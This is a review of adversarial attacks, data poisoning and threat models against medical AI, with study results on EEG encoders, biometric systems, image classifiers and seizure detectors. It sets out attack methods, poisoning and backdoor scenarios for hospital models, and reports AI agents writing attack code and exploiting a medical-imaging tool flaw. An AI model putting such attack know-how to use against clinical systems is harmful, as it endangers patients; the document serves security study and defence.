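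The white-box assumption is weakest for a **cloud service**. The model stays on the provider's machines, and an outsider sees at most its outputs for recordings they submit through an account that the provider can limit or close. An employee could still copy the parameters, and Bagley and colleagues point out that processor flaws such as Spectre and Meltdown have let one program read another's memory on the same machine. An attacker may not need to break into the server at all if the provider built its model from publicly available parts.

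### What a public encoder gives away

Research groups have published large neural networks trained on big, mixed collections of EEG recordings. Such a network, called an encoder, turns a recording into a list of numbers that summarises it. A company can download one, adapt it to detect seizures and keep the adapted model secret. *SW-ProxyCE* (Cong, Liu and Wu, August 2026) tests how much that secrecy protects the model. The attacker has the public encoder and 20 labelled recordings of each class, but never sees or queries the company's model.

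The attack first averages the encodings of the labelled recordings to get one typical encoding, p, for each class c. It then measures how closely a new recording x resembles each class:

s_c(x) = cos( z(x), p_c )

L(x, y) = −log( exp(s_y(x)) / Σ_c exp(s_c(x)) )

z(x) is the encoding of x, and the cosine is 1 when two encodings point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. L is a loss that grows as the recording looks less like its true class y. Suppose a seizure recording has a similarity of 0.8 to the typical seizure and 0.3 to the typical non-seizure, which gives a loss of 0.47. If a perturbation changes these to 0.4 and 0.6, the loss rises to 0.80 and the recording now resembles a non-seizure more. Cong and colleagues computed the perturbation with one step of FGSM. They also rescaled the encodings so that ordinary differences between people and sessions would count for less.

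No sample could change by more than 0.1 standard deviations of its channel, which is 2 microvolts on a channel with a standard deviation of 20 microvolts.

Cong and colleagues attacked models for three tasks, built on three general-purpose encoders. In half of the tests, the victim had left the encoder unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top. In the other half, it had retrained the whole network. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each class, so guessing scores 50% on a two-class task. Their results give these average losses for each task, in percentage points:

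| Task | Encoder left unchanged | Whole network retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined movement (four classes) | 37.2 | 19.2 |
| Emotion (three classes) | 30.0 | 14.3 |
| Seizure detection (two classes) | 28.1 | 8.6 |

The average loss across all 36 tests was 22.9 points. An older attack that uses the encoder without any labelled recordings caused a loss of 5.9 points, and random noise usually caused very little. Users of a fourth encoder, built specifically for imagined movement, were even more exposed, with losses of 44 to 60 points.

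The seizure results are the most relevant to medicine. On patients whose recordings were not in the training data, the detectors' balanced accuracy was only 54% to 68% before any attack. Nobody would sell a detector that close to guessing, so these failures under attack are little evidence about real products. The two best detectors were built by retraining the whole network and were tested on patients whose recordings were in the training data. Under attack, one fell from 85.5% to 63.4%, and the other only from 81.8% to 77.4%. A company that retrains a public encoder might therefore end up with a model that is badly exposed or hardly exposed, and it would have to test that model to find out.

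The attacker doesn't need recordings from the company's own source. When Cong and colleagues took the labelled examples for imagined movement from one person in a different dataset, recorded with different equipment, the average loss was still 16.7 points. Even with a single example per class, the victims lost between 2.4 and 19.3 points.

However, this study removes only half of premise 3. The attacker still has to know which encoder the company used, have the complete recording and its correct label, and insert the altered version just before the private model processes it. An attacker who controls a phone or server could do that, but one with access only to the electrodes could not.

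### When the attacker sees only yes or no

Tapal and Bagley (2026) gave their main attacker much less access in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems*. In September 2026, they tested systems that identify people by their EEG. Such a system measures how the signals at different electrodes vary together and compares this pattern with a stored template. The attacker cannot see the template or the model and learns only whether the system accepted each attempt.

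The attacker starts with somebody else's EEG and has 1,000 attempts to pass it off as the victim's. On each attempt, an algorithm picks one of eight kinds of change, such as adding noise or mixing the signal from one electrode into another. It scores the result, with 70% of the score for acceptance and 30% for keeping the change small. Over time, it favors the kinds of change that have scored well but still tries the others occasionally.

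Tapal and Bagley ran this on six public datasets. With the threshold set to reject about 10% of genuine users, the systems accepted impostors at these rates:

| What people did during the recording | Unaltered recording of someone else | After the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Watched a rapid series of images (2 datasets) | 10% and 11% | 14% and 16% |
| Imagined hand movements (2 datasets) | 0% and 7% | 0% and 5% |
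| Rested (2 datasets, eyes open and closed) | 81% to 90% | 76% to 86% |

A system that uses resting EEG to identify people fails even without an attack, accepting more than four out of five strangers. The attacker's changes only made acceptance less likely. Such systems even accepted 46% of recordings that people had made while doing one of the other tasks. Keeping the model secret doesn't help, because the system accepts strangers' unaltered recordings. Tapal and Bagley conclude that nobody should use resting EEG to identify people.

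The black-box attacker achieved little where the system could tell people apart. The gains of 3 and 5 points on the image task are smaller than the variation between people. A stronger attack, which trained a substitute model on enrolment data, reached 11% on one of the imagined-movement datasets, mainly because of six of the 20 people. Allowing 1,000 attempts is also generous, since a login could lock after a handful of failures.

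Few medical models give an attacker even this much feedback. For example, someone interfering with a seizure detector on a ward may never see its output. The two EEG studies tested different systems, so their numbers are not directly comparable, but they suggest that an attacker learns more from a shared encoder than from a long series of yes-or-no answers.

### Getting at the training data

To poison a model, an attacker needs access to its training data, perhaps months before the model goes into use, but not to a patient's live signal or the finished model. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, point out that many hospital jobs provide access to training data. Radiology technicians, pathology staff, people who maintain health records, data analysts and research coordinators all add or handle data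 that may later train a model.

Abtahi and colleagues reviewed 41 security studies in January 2026 and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned samples are enough to compromise a health-care model. The planted error then typically appears on at least 60% of the inputs that contain the attacker's trigger. They argue that the attack depends on the number of poisoned samples rather than their share of the data, so a larger dataset offers no protection. For example, 250 poisoned images make up 0.025% of a million-image dataset, but three to five training passes still expose the model to the trigger 750 to 1,250 times. The clean images don't contain the trigger, so adding more of them does little to make the model unlearn it.

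Most of the evidence for the 100 to 500 figure comes from experiments on standard language datasets, everyday photographs or simulations, not from medical models. Abtahi and colleagues summarise it in a table of six kinds of system, with medical uses such as "clinical decision support" listed beside each. Only the row on convolutional networks for images mentions medical data ("some medical imaging datasets"), and no row covers heart traces, brain recordings or laboratory values. The main reference for the row on vision transformers is a study from 2018, two years before researchers introduced that type of network.

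Joe and colleagues planted backdoors using intensive-care records, and Meng and colleagues did so using EEG, so poisoning can work on such data. Neither result shows that a few hundred samples would be enough to poison a large medical model, although nothing about medical data obviously makes poisoning harder.

Abtahi and colleagues also describe eight hypothetical attacks on hospitals. Their estimates of how long each would go undetected, often 6 to 12 months or more, are based on expert judgement. In one scenario, a pneumonia detector learns to miss the disease in a particular group of patients. The patients' own characteristics act as the trigger, so the attacker does not have to alter inputs after training, as they would in an ordinary backdoor attack.

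Another scenario requires no break-in. Over 12 to 18 months, 200 to 500 recruits book real appointments and tell doctors scripted stories, which AI note-taking software writes into the recruits' medical records. A model is later trained on those records. Abtahi and colleagues estimate the cost at $20,000 to $200,000, but they have low confidence in this scenario and know of no precedent.

Public medical encoders can also be poisoned before their release. This could affect every hospital that adapts the encoder, a number Abtahi and colleagues estimate at 50 to 200. Some backdoors survive each hospital's retraining, so a hospital that downloads an encoder has to trust its makers as well as worry about who else has a copy.

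### How much skill an attack takes

Medtronic told patients in a 2019 letter that an intruder would need "special technical skills and equipment" (Gordon, 2019, *Medtronic recalls some insulin pumps as FDA warns they could be hacked*). Both are now easier to get. Bagley and colleagues note that basic tools for electromagnetic fault injection cost less than a few hundred dollars. AI agents, language models that can write and run code on their own, can supply some of the skill.

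Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, measured part of that skill in June and published the results in July. Each agent received a trained clinical model, patient data and written instructions for a security audit. It had to program four tests:

- an FGSM attack computed on a substitute model;
- an attack that guesses whether a given patient's record was in the training data;
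- a check of whether the predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs;
- a measurement of how far a record must move towards one with the opposite label before the prediction changes.

The agent then had to combine the results into one score. Three of the six versions of the task used measurements from breast-cancer biopsies, and the other three used eight basic features of intensive-care patients, such as heart rate and age.

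Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each completed all 18 runs correctly, for totals of about $12 and $8 respectively. GPT-4o, an older model, completed 11 of 18 for about $27. In five of its seven failures, it stopped before writing the answer to a file. Claude took about 25 minutes for all six versions, while Eniolade estimates that a manual audit would take weeks. All three models are now well behind the best available, so these figures probably understate what an agent can do today.

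The task was easier than a real attack because the instructions contained pseudocode, a step-by-step outline of each test, so the agents had to implement known methods but not choose or invent any. The targets were also simpler than a deep network that reads a waveform: one was logistic regression and the other two were made of decision trees. Still, the results show that writing the code for a standard attack is no longer much of an obstacle for someone who can describe it.

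An agent can run an audit correctly without knowing what the result means. The substitute model in the FGSM test was always a logistic regression. The attack destroyed almost all of a logistic regression breast-cancer model's ability to rank patients, but it had no effect on the models built with XGBoost, a decision-tree method, and trained on adversarial examples. Eniolade acknowledges that those models may be robust, or the substitute may have been too different from them for the attack to expose their weak points. An agent that reports a perfect robustness score here has followed its instructions, but the hospital still doesn't know whether the model is safe from an attacker with a better substitute.

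Attackers can use the same skill, but an agent that can program FGSM still needs a model and patient data to use it on. Eniolade supplied both, so the test doesn't show whether an agent could have obtained either or put an altered record back into a hospital's system.

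## Who would attack, and whether a simpler method would serve

An attacker with the skill to compute a perturbation and the access to use it will still weigh it against other methods. A dishonest clinic could alter an X-ray to fool a model, but it could also type a false diagnosis into the bill. Premise 4 is that the attacker would choose the perturbation. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) presents the best-known argument that people in medicine would choose it. In the same year, Gilmer and colleagues questioned whether attackers in any field would.

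### Attacks on three image classifiers

Finlayson and colleagues trained three classifiers on public images. The first used retinal photographs to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, at a stage that calls for a specialist. The second used chest X-rays to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and the third was meant to distinguish melanoma from harmless moles. All three started from ResNet-50, a network already trained to classify everyday photographs.

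They attacked each classifier with 20 steps of PGD at ε = 0.02, which is about five brightness steps if pixel values run from 0 to 1. They also computed adversarial patches. A patch is a conspicuous picture within the picture, and one patch causes errors on many images wherever it lands, so someone could stick it on a camera lens. As a control, they pasted in patches made from real images that the classifier had most confidently assigned to the wrong answer they were aiming for. For the transfer attacks, they used a separately trained network of the same design. The classifiers had these accuracies:

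| Images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, transferred | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Control patch from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial patch, transferred | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |

They considered the PGD changes imperceptible but describe no test with readers.

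The control patches cut both classifiers' AUROC to near 0.5, the level expected from guessing. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one, and it fell from 0.94 to 0.54 on the chest X-rays and from 0.86 to 0.48 on the skin images. Accuracy on the X-rays fell by less than three points, probably because most of them showed no pneumothorax, so a model that nearly always answers "healthy" is usually right. An attacker who only wanted to make these two classifiers useless could therefore have pasted in a piece of a real image, and would have needed a computed attack only to get a chosen wrong answer nearly every time.

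### Why medicine might attract attackers

Finlayson and colleagues also argued that people have financial reasons to attack medical AI. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on health care in 2016, and one estimate put medical fraud in 2011 as high as $272 billion. Payments often depend on diagnosis codes, and some providers "upcode", choosing the codes that pay most. Insurers already demanded test results as proof of some diagnoses. Finlayson and colleagues expected them to start demanding confirmation by an algorithm, which would let anyone who could manipulate the algorithm influence payments. They made a similar argument about drug trials. One study put the median revenue of a cancer drug at $1.67 billion four years after approval, and regulators were starting to accept measurements from scans as evidence that a drug works.

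They also gave technical reasons why medicine is exposed:

- Specialists often disagree about the right answer. An attacker who alters only borderline images leaves a reviewer with little to object to.
- Hospitals take X-rays and scans in fixed positions at fixed exposures, so a perturbation doesn't have to survive changes of light and angle, as it would on a road sign.
- Hospitals update software slowly. In 2013, most still coded diagnoses with a system from 1978, although its successor had come out in 1990. A weakness that everyone knows about could stay open for years.
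- Most medical image models start from one of a few public networks, which makes transfer attacks easier.

The point about disagreement applies at least as well to ECGs, since experts often disagreed about the PhysioNet recordings. Standardisation helps the attacker less with ECGs. Stored ECG files have a standard format, but an attacker at the electrodes can't control the timing of the heartbeat.

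A fraudulent clinic could also skip the computation and submit a photograph of another patient's melanoma, but Finlayson and colleagues explain that an insurer might detect the substitution. Retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs are often as individual as fingerprints, so the insurer's software could compare each new image with the patient's earlier ones. It could also search for images it had already received. A perturbed image passes both checks because it is new and shows the right patient.

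This is a good reason to prefer a perturbation to a swap, but forgers now have a third option. *SoK* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of security research on healthcare AI, describes Jekyll, a system that turns a chest X-ray or retinal image into one that appears to show a disease of the attacker's choice. If the forgery keeps the patient's other features, it too can pass both checks. It can also fool a human auditor, whereas an auditor who opens a perturbed photograph still sees a harmless mole. In a 2026 study, board-certified radiologists could not reliably detect X-rays made entirely by AI (Patel, *Radiologists Can't Spot AI Deepfake X-Rays, Study Finds*).

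How well identity checks work also depends on the kind of data. A heartbeat can help to identify a person, so software might catch a fraudster who submits somebody else's ECG. Tapal and Bagley found that a resting EEG is much less useful for this, so a fraudster who has somebody else's resting EEG would have little reason to compute an adversarial perturbation.

### Five classes of input

Gilmer and colleagues ask how likely a motivated attacker is to choose a perturbation over a method that involves no machine learning. In their best-known example, researchers had designed stickers to make a self-driving car misread a stop sign, but anyone who wants to cause a crash can knock the sign over, which works in any light and from any angle. Another example is a cheque altered so that a cash machine reads a larger amount. A bank clerk who sees that the payment doesn't match the image will reverse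 the payment, so an ordinary forgery that also fools the clerk is more useful to the attacker.

They sort attacks by what the attacker is free to submit:

- Indistinguishable perturbation: the attacker starts from an input that they didn't choose and can change it only in ways that no human would detect.
- Content-preserving perturbation: the attacker also starts from a given input but can change it visibly, as long as the content survives. People who stream pay-per-view boxing illegally crop or re-film the picture to evade detection software, and their viewers put up with it.
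- Non-suspicious input: the attacker can submit anything that looks real to a human observer, such as another person's heart trace.
- Content-constrained input: the attacker can submit anything that carries a particular content. A spam email must still advertise the product, and a false insurance claim must still ask for the money.
- Unconstrained input: the attacker can submit anything at all, like a thief who tries to unlock a stolen phone's face recognition in private.

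Most papers on defences assume attacks close to the indistinguishable class. Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing example of a real system where an attacker would need such an attack. They accept that a less visible attack may last longer or be easier to deny, but an attacker who can't produce one can still succeed with a visible attack.

An attacker also gains less from making a change invisible to humans when the original file still exists. A radiologist may see no difference between the original and altered versions, but a computer can subtract one from the other and find a change of any size, unless other software has legitimately re-encoded the file.

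In the simplest attack that Gilmer and colleagues describe, the test set attack, the attacker submits unaltered inputs and waits for the model to make a mistake. The skin classifier described above got 12.4% of unaltered images wrong. If it made errors equally often on harmless and malignant moles, a clinic that submitted 1,000 photographs of harmless moles would get about 124 false diagnoses of melanoma. Each photograph would be genuine, new and of the right patient, so it would pass the same identity checks as a perturbed one. A defence that made the classifier less accurate on unaltered images would give the clinic more false diagnoses.

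### Five possible attackers

Ono and colleagues fed false signals into a volunteer's ECG. They list four kinds of attacker for a system in which a wearable device sends ECG traces to a central classifier. A patient might fake normal heartbeats to avoid paying for treatment. Hospital personnel might fake an illness to bill for unnecessary procedures, and a device manufacturer might conspire with them. Third-party healthcare organisations, such as insurers and pharmacies, might have the most money at stake, but they have little access to the device and would need an accomplice.

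Ono and colleagues think hospital personnel best fit the role of attacker. These staff maintain the devices, may be able to learn about the model, and are the people who would otherwise notice a strange trace. Because they are the ones who would notice it, they also have less need for a subtle attack.

The table applies the two lists to five cases.

| Case | Attacker on Ono and colleagues' list | Class of input | Would anyone compare it with an original? | Simplest alternative |
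|---|---|---|---|---|
| A patient hides an arrhythmia | Patient | Non-suspicious | Unlikely, because the patient supplies the only recording | Ask a healthy person to use the device |
| A clinic inflates a diagnosis | Hospital personnel | Non-suspicious for a trace, content-constrained for a claim | Only if an auditor asks for the archived file | Edit the report or the bill |
| A trial sponsor shifts an endpoint | None; the third-party organisation is closest | Content-preserving, or indistinguishable if reviewers have the originals | Possibly, if the hospitals keep the scans | Edit or leave out results |
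| A third party harms a device user | None | Unconstrained | No, because the device acts at once | Send a false command or disable the device |
| A wearer earns an insurance reward | Patient | Unconstrained | No | Lend the watch to someone fitter |

A patient who wants to hide atrial fibrillation may not even need a friend's recording. In many people the arrhythmia comes and goes, so they can record several traces and send a normal one. As in the test set attack, the input is unaltered, but here the model classifies it correctly. A perturbation becomes more attractive if a nurse attaches the electrodes and watches the recording, but the patient then has less chance to interfere. Ono and colleagues believe that their method could hide an arrhythmia, but they tested it only for adding false ones. Chang and colleagues mention patients with the opposite aim, who want to look ill to move up a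 waiting list for surgery. These patients could submit a sick person's recording instead of perturbing their own.

Clinics already commit fraud without attacking a model. Finlayson and colleagues mention a Florida dermatologist who performed more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures and was sentenced to 22 years in prison. Chang and colleagues cite a US case against 193 people, including 76 doctors, nurse practitioners and other medical professionals, over schemes that caused $1.6 billion in losses. A perturbation would be useful to a clinic only if the insurer ran its own model on the image. Even then, the clinic could start by submitting its borderline cases unaltered. Perturbing those images would raise the share that the model approves, perhaps to nearly all, and a human reviewer would find it hard to prove any single diagnosis wrong. This is among the most plausible uses of a perturbation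 that anyone has suggested in medicine.

The trial sponsor has a better reason than most attackers to be subtle, because outside experts may examine published scans for years. Finlayson and colleagues imagine a regulator that requires a model to measure tumours and a company that perturbs the scans to make the tumours seem to shrink. But in a blinded trial, the people who handle the scans don't know who received the drug, and if they made every tumour look smaller, the comparison group would seem to improve too. They would first have to find out who was in which group, and a radiologist who remeasured the tumours could still expose them.

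The four attackers listed by Ono and colleagues all want money, and none wants to hurt the patient. Someone who did could have sent commands to the insulin pumps that Medtronic recalled in 2019. Slightly wrong glucose readings might be harder to trace afterwards than a false command, because they would look like a faulty sensor. But an attacker could get the same advantage by simply falsifying the readings, without searching for a weakness in a neural network.

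A wearer seeking the insurance reward has even less need for a subtle attack. If only software checks the data, the wearer can submit any signal the software accepts, including a real one recorded while a fitter person wears the watch.

### Evidence of real attacks

News and web searches found no confirmed case of an adversarial perturbation used against a medical AI system in service, and only one claimed case. AI Security Wire's *Incident Report* describes an attack on an unnamed hospital trust in the east of England, which it says was confirmed in May 2026. According to the report, an intruder altered 340 to 400 chest X-rays over about six weeks as they passed from the hospital's archive to an AI screening system. The intruder reportedly used a universal perturbation of at most 4/255 to hide signs of disease. Radiologists also reviewed every case.

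There are good reasons to doubt this account. The site is anonymous, it doesn't name the vendor, and no independent confirmation has surfaced. The technical details are also inconsistent. The perturbation supposedly produced confident negative results, yet the vendor noticed the attack because scores had moved towards the middle of the range. The report gives no motive. If the account is true, the intruder could overwrite the files on their way to the model and could have replaced them with healthy X-rays. Radiologists who read the archived originals would never have seen the replacements.

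Earlier reviews also found little evidence of real attacks. The Berkman Klein Center (2019), announcing a follow-up article in *Science* by Finlayson and others, wrote that adversarial examples had "yet to make a significant impact in the wild". Most of the notable incidents listed in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning-Powered Networks* (2023) were demonstrations by researchers, even though *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) had repeated a forecast that 30% of cyberattacks on AI systems through 2022 would use poisoned data, stolen models or adversarial examples. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examined supposedly real cases, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI. It needed separate categories for attacks that academics had run without malice and for plausible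 attacks that nobody had confirmed.

Criminal attacks on hospitals are well documented, and most use simpler methods than adversarial examples. In 2024, a ransomware gang attacked Synnovis, which runs laboratory services for the UK's National Health Service (NHS). *Scale of Synnovis breach widens as Essex NHS Trust comes forward* (Scroxton, 2026) reports that, two years later, another NHS trust confirmed the attackers had stolen its patients' data. *Radiology vs. ransomware* (Healthcare in Europe, 2026) reports a warning from four people who wrote new security guidelines that radiology departments are particularly vulnerable to cyberattacks.

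Attackers can exploit ordinary bugs in medical AI software. Bureau of AI's *China-linked actor's AI agents on Cairn exploited a MONAI Label zero-day* summarises a case, discovered by Amazon, in which AI agents broke into university servers through MONAI Label, a tool for annotating medical images. The agents used a flaw that let them write files anywhere on the server, and took about 11 minutes to go from exploring the software to writing files this way.

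Hospital insiders also misuse their access, but the reported cases mainly involve reading records. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, received more than 300 reports of unauthorised access from health organisations in 2026, according to its *UK health sector warned to tackle medical record snooping* (2026). Some staff had looked up people they knew or shared information with others.

Of the studies that Chang and colleagues surveyed, 43.8% were about evasion attacks and only 8.2% were about attacks that make a model unavailable, which ransomware can do by locking the system that runs the model. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), which draws on experience with systems in use, describes unsophisticated attacks as more probable than adversarial examples and just as hard to defend against.

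A successful perturbation might go unnoticed, and hospitals don't publish everything they find. IBTimes UK's *NHS Data Breach Crisis Revealed as Only 400 of Almost 3,000 Cases* (2026) reported that NHS trusts had investigated 2,914 breaches of patient data since 2021 and referred only 409 to the regulator. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that no attack has ever happened, but better evidence that perturbation attacks on hospitals are not yet common, because frequent attacks would probably have produced at least one well-documented case.

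Criminals may also change their methods. In AuntMinnieEurope's *When your AI reads the ransom note*, the radiologist Renato Cuocolo imagines an extortionist who slips a few false images into an archive and charges the hospital for a list of them. The attack would work only if neither doctors nor software could spot the false images, so the extortionist would need convincing forgeries rather than perturbations that affect only a model.

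### Testing without an attacker

Even if nobody ever perturbs a heart trace, a hospital may want to know how easily a model changes its answer. Gilmer and colleagues, for all their doubts about the security argument, say that errors found by an attack algorithm are still errors and worth removing if possible. An attack algorithm can also estimate how close a decision lies to an error. For a correctly classified input x, this distance is

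d(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which M(x + δ) ≠ M(x)

where M is the model and ‖δ‖ the size of the change. In the earlier linear model of a heart trace, changing every sample by ε can move the score by up to 30ε. A trace that scores 0.3 above the threshold is therefore 0.01 away from a different label, while one that scores 3 above it is 0.1 away. Both get the label "atrial fibrillation" and count equally towards the model's accuracy, but a doctor might want to look at the first one again.

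*Adversarial Examples* (2018) makes a similar case for small perturbations. According to the paper, attackers are unlikely to prefer them, but a worn sensor or a slight shift in the data can also change the input a little.

However, d(x) measures the distance in the worst direction, and wear or noise rarely changes the input in that direction. In the linear model, random changes would typically have to be about 55 times as large to move the score as far. A small d(x) is therefore a reason to test the model on realistic noise, but it doesn't predict how often the model will fail.

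Attacks can also reveal that a model relies on something clinicians ignore. Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, used an image generator to redraw X-rays until a classifier gave the wrong answer. On a test for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the attacks cut AUROC to between 0.39 and 0.56, depending on the classifier. Clinicians' readings stayed the same for 95.9% of the altered images, but for only 73.8% when the classifiers had to detect many diseases at once. In the other 26.2%, the redrawing may have changed the visible evidence, so a model that changed its answer was not necessarily wrong.

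Running such a test doesn't make a model worse for ordinary patients, but training it to pass the test often does. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on how often attackers appear. If every error costs the same, a defended model makes fewer errors overall only when the share of inputs that come from an attacker exceeds

p = a / (a + r)

where a is the accuracy that the defence loses on ordinary inputs and r the accuracy that it gains on attacked ones. For one defence of an image classifier, Gilmer and colleagues give a break-even share of 7.1%. If an undefended model gets every attacked image wrong, Bunzel's averages for CIFAR-10 put the break-even point at about 12%, or one input in eight.

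## What robustness should measure when the output affects a patient

The break-even calculation for a defence assumes that every error is equally harmful, which is rarely true in medicine. Premise 5, that a changed output is a harm, makes the same assumption. It also leaves out harm that involves no wrong label, such as when a seizure alarm sounds a minute late.

### What robust accuracy leaves out

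Robust accuracy, the standard score for images, has this formula:

RA = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[ M(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ in Δ ]

n is the number of test images, M the model, yᵢ the correct label of image xᵢ and Δ the perturbation set. The bracket counts as 1 if the condition inside it holds and as 0 otherwise. Photographs are separate from one another, so counting them one by one makes sense.

Suppose a seizure detector labels every second of a continuous 24-hour EEG recording, 86,400 labels in all, and the patient has one seizure that lasts a minute. A detector that never raises an alarm is right 99.93% of the time. A detector that catches the whole seizure but mislabels 86 seconds of ordinary EEG scores slightly lower, at 99.90%. That score is the same whether the 86 errors form one false alarm lasting nearly a minute and a half or 86 separate ones.

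The timing of the errors also matters. If the detector misses the first 30 seconds of the 60-second seizure, the alarm is half a minute late, but if it misses the last 30, the alarm is on time.

A useful test of a monitor measures its performance on events. For a seizure detector, that means how many seizures it caught, how many false alarms it raised per day and how long it took to raise each alarm. The importance of each measure depends on who or what acts on the output. A nurse can check the patient and dismiss a false alarm, though staff may switch off a detector that raises hundreds a day. An insulin pump that acts on a false reading may deliver insulin that can't be removed.

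### An audit of four seizure detectors

*RobustSeiz* (Mohammadi and Zarei, September 2026) applies event counts to four neural networks that detect seizures in scalp EEG. The smallest, EEGNet, has 1,649 parameters. The largest, SeizureTransformer, has 44 million and won a competition in 2025. The other two are EEGWaveNet and EventNet. The recordings total about 1,250 hours from 80 patients across three public datasets. Mohammadi and Zarei did not test a detector on any dataset it had trained on or whose channels it could not use, which left eight of the twelve detector-dataset pairs.

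Each combination was run on the unaltered recordings and then under 36 altered settings. Seventeen settings imitate a change in the recording environment, such as a lost electrode, a drying contact, a coarse digitiser or a different filter. Thirteen add noise, such as white noise, mains hum or sudden spikes. The other six are white-box attacks that use one step of FGSM, in three sizes, with half designed to suppress alarms and half to trigger them.

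An alarm counts as a detection if it overlaps the period from 30 seconds before a seizure to 60 seconds after it. Sensitivity is the share of seizures detected, and precision is the share of alarms that are correct. The main score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × sensitivity × precision / (sensitivity + precision)

Mohammadi and Zarei counted a drop in F1 as material if it was at least 0.02 and the 95% confidence interval for the change lay entirely below zero.

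| Kind of change | Tests | Material losses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording environment | 136 | 34 | 25% |
| Noise | 104 | 23 | 22% |
| Attack | 48 | 32 | 67% |

Across 288 tests, chance alone could produce about seven such results, so most of the 89 losses are probably real.

The counts make weak detectors look more robust than they are, because F1 can't fall below zero. On the Siena dataset, EEGWaveNet started with an F1 of 0.08 and about 140 false alarms a day. No setting lowered its F1 by more than 0.02, but the largest possible drop was only 0.08.

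Mohammadi and Zarei conclude that robustness was independent of accuracy on clean recordings. Their evidence is a rank correlation of 0.50 across eight combinations, which are too few to show whether the two are linked. EventNet's results are more persuasive. It had the best F1 of the four models on recordings from Temple University Hospital, 0.71, but its F1 fell by 0.33 with noise from poor electrode contact and by 0.43 under an attack.

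### Silent failure and alarm flooding

The results for SeizureTransformer on the Temple recordings show why a single score is not enough:

| Change to the input | Sensitivity | False alarms per day | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 16.7 | 0.62 |
| White noise, 20 decibels below the signal | 0.56 | 14.9 | 0.63 |
| Slow regular drift, 50 microvolts | 0.53 | 3.2 | 0.67 |
| Electrode-contact noise, 200 microvolts | 0.06 | 0.8 | 0.10 |
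| Attack to suppress alarms, 5% | 0.04 | 9.6 | 0.07 |
| Attack to trigger alarms, 5% | 0.96 | 242.8 | 0.33 |

Mohammadi and Zarei call the effect of the contact noise a silent failure. The detector missed nearly all the seizures, and because its false alarms also almost stopped, staff would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

The attack designed to trigger alarms caused the opposite failure, alarm flooding, with a false alarm about every six minutes. Sensitivity rose to 0.96, so the attack would look like an improvement if only missed seizures were counted. Many of the extra detections are probably alarms that happened to be sounding when a seizure began. The same kind of attack on EEGNet, using the CHB-MIT dataset, raised the share of detections that came before the seizure from 23% to as much as 96%.

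Noise can cause a flood of false alarms even without an attacker. EventNet does no filtering of its own, and strong white noise multiplied its false alarms on the Siena recordings by 17.

The slow drift in the table raised F1 slightly, although the detector caught fewer seizures. The rise is within the margin of error, but it shows how F1 can hide a drop in sensitivity. A family that has to get up for every alarm might gladly accept four points less sensitivity to have three false alarms a day instead of seventeen. That trade could be bad for a patient whose seizures are often dangerous.

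F1 also doesn't measure the harm from late alarms. Doctors treat a convulsive seizure that lasts five minutes as an emergency, and later treatment leads to worse outcomes. An attack designed to suppress alarms raised SeizureTransformer's median delay from 9 to 71 seconds, leaving 62 fewer seconds to respond before the five-minute mark.

That median covers only the seizures the detector still caught, about one in nine. Some of those catches may have been luck, since an alarm still counts up to a minute after the seizure ends. The share of all seizures that trigger an alarm within, say, 30 seconds would reflect both missed seizures and late alarms.

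A detector's confidence is a poor indicator of failure. To measure confidence, Mohammadi and Zarei ran two of the networks several times on the same recording, with random parts of the network switched off, and checked how often the runs agreed. Agreement fell in only 13 of 53 cases of material loss. It rose in 23, mostly because noise made the network classify seizures as ordinary EEG more consistently.

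### Why slow noise weakens a seizure

A drying electrode adds slow voltage changes, below about 1 hertz, which a detector's filter should mostly remove. The damage comes from normalisation, the preprocessing step that divides each channel by its standard deviation over the whole recording.

Let s be the EEG and n the noise, with standard deviations σₛ and σₙ. On a clean recording, the network receives s/σₛ. If the noise is independent of the EEG, their variances add, so the detector divides the noisy recording by √(σₛ² + σₙ²) instead. The EEG within it shrinks by the factor

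g = σₛ / √(σₛ² + σₙ²) = 1 / √(1 + σₙ²/σₛ²)

For example, if the standard deviation is 30 microvolts for the EEG and 40 for the noise, the divisor rises from 30 to 50 and g is 0.6. A 90-microvolt seizure wave then reaches the network as 1.8 instead of 3. A later filter can remove the noise but can't undo the division, so the seizure stays at 60% of the height the network was trained on.

Mohammadi and Zarei measured g on twelve of the Temple recordings. The table sets their median values beside each detector's sensitivity on the full set:

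| Peak of the noise | SeizureTransformer, g | Sensitivity | EEGNet, g | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 1 | 0.57 | 1 | 0.58 |
| 50 microvolts | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| 100 microvolts | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 200 microvolts | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

Where g was about 0.28, both detectors caught fewer than one seizure in ten, even though the noise was twice as high for one as for the other. This supports the explanation but doesn't make it complete, because EventNet doesn't normalise at all and its sensitivity still fell from 0.64 to 0.24.

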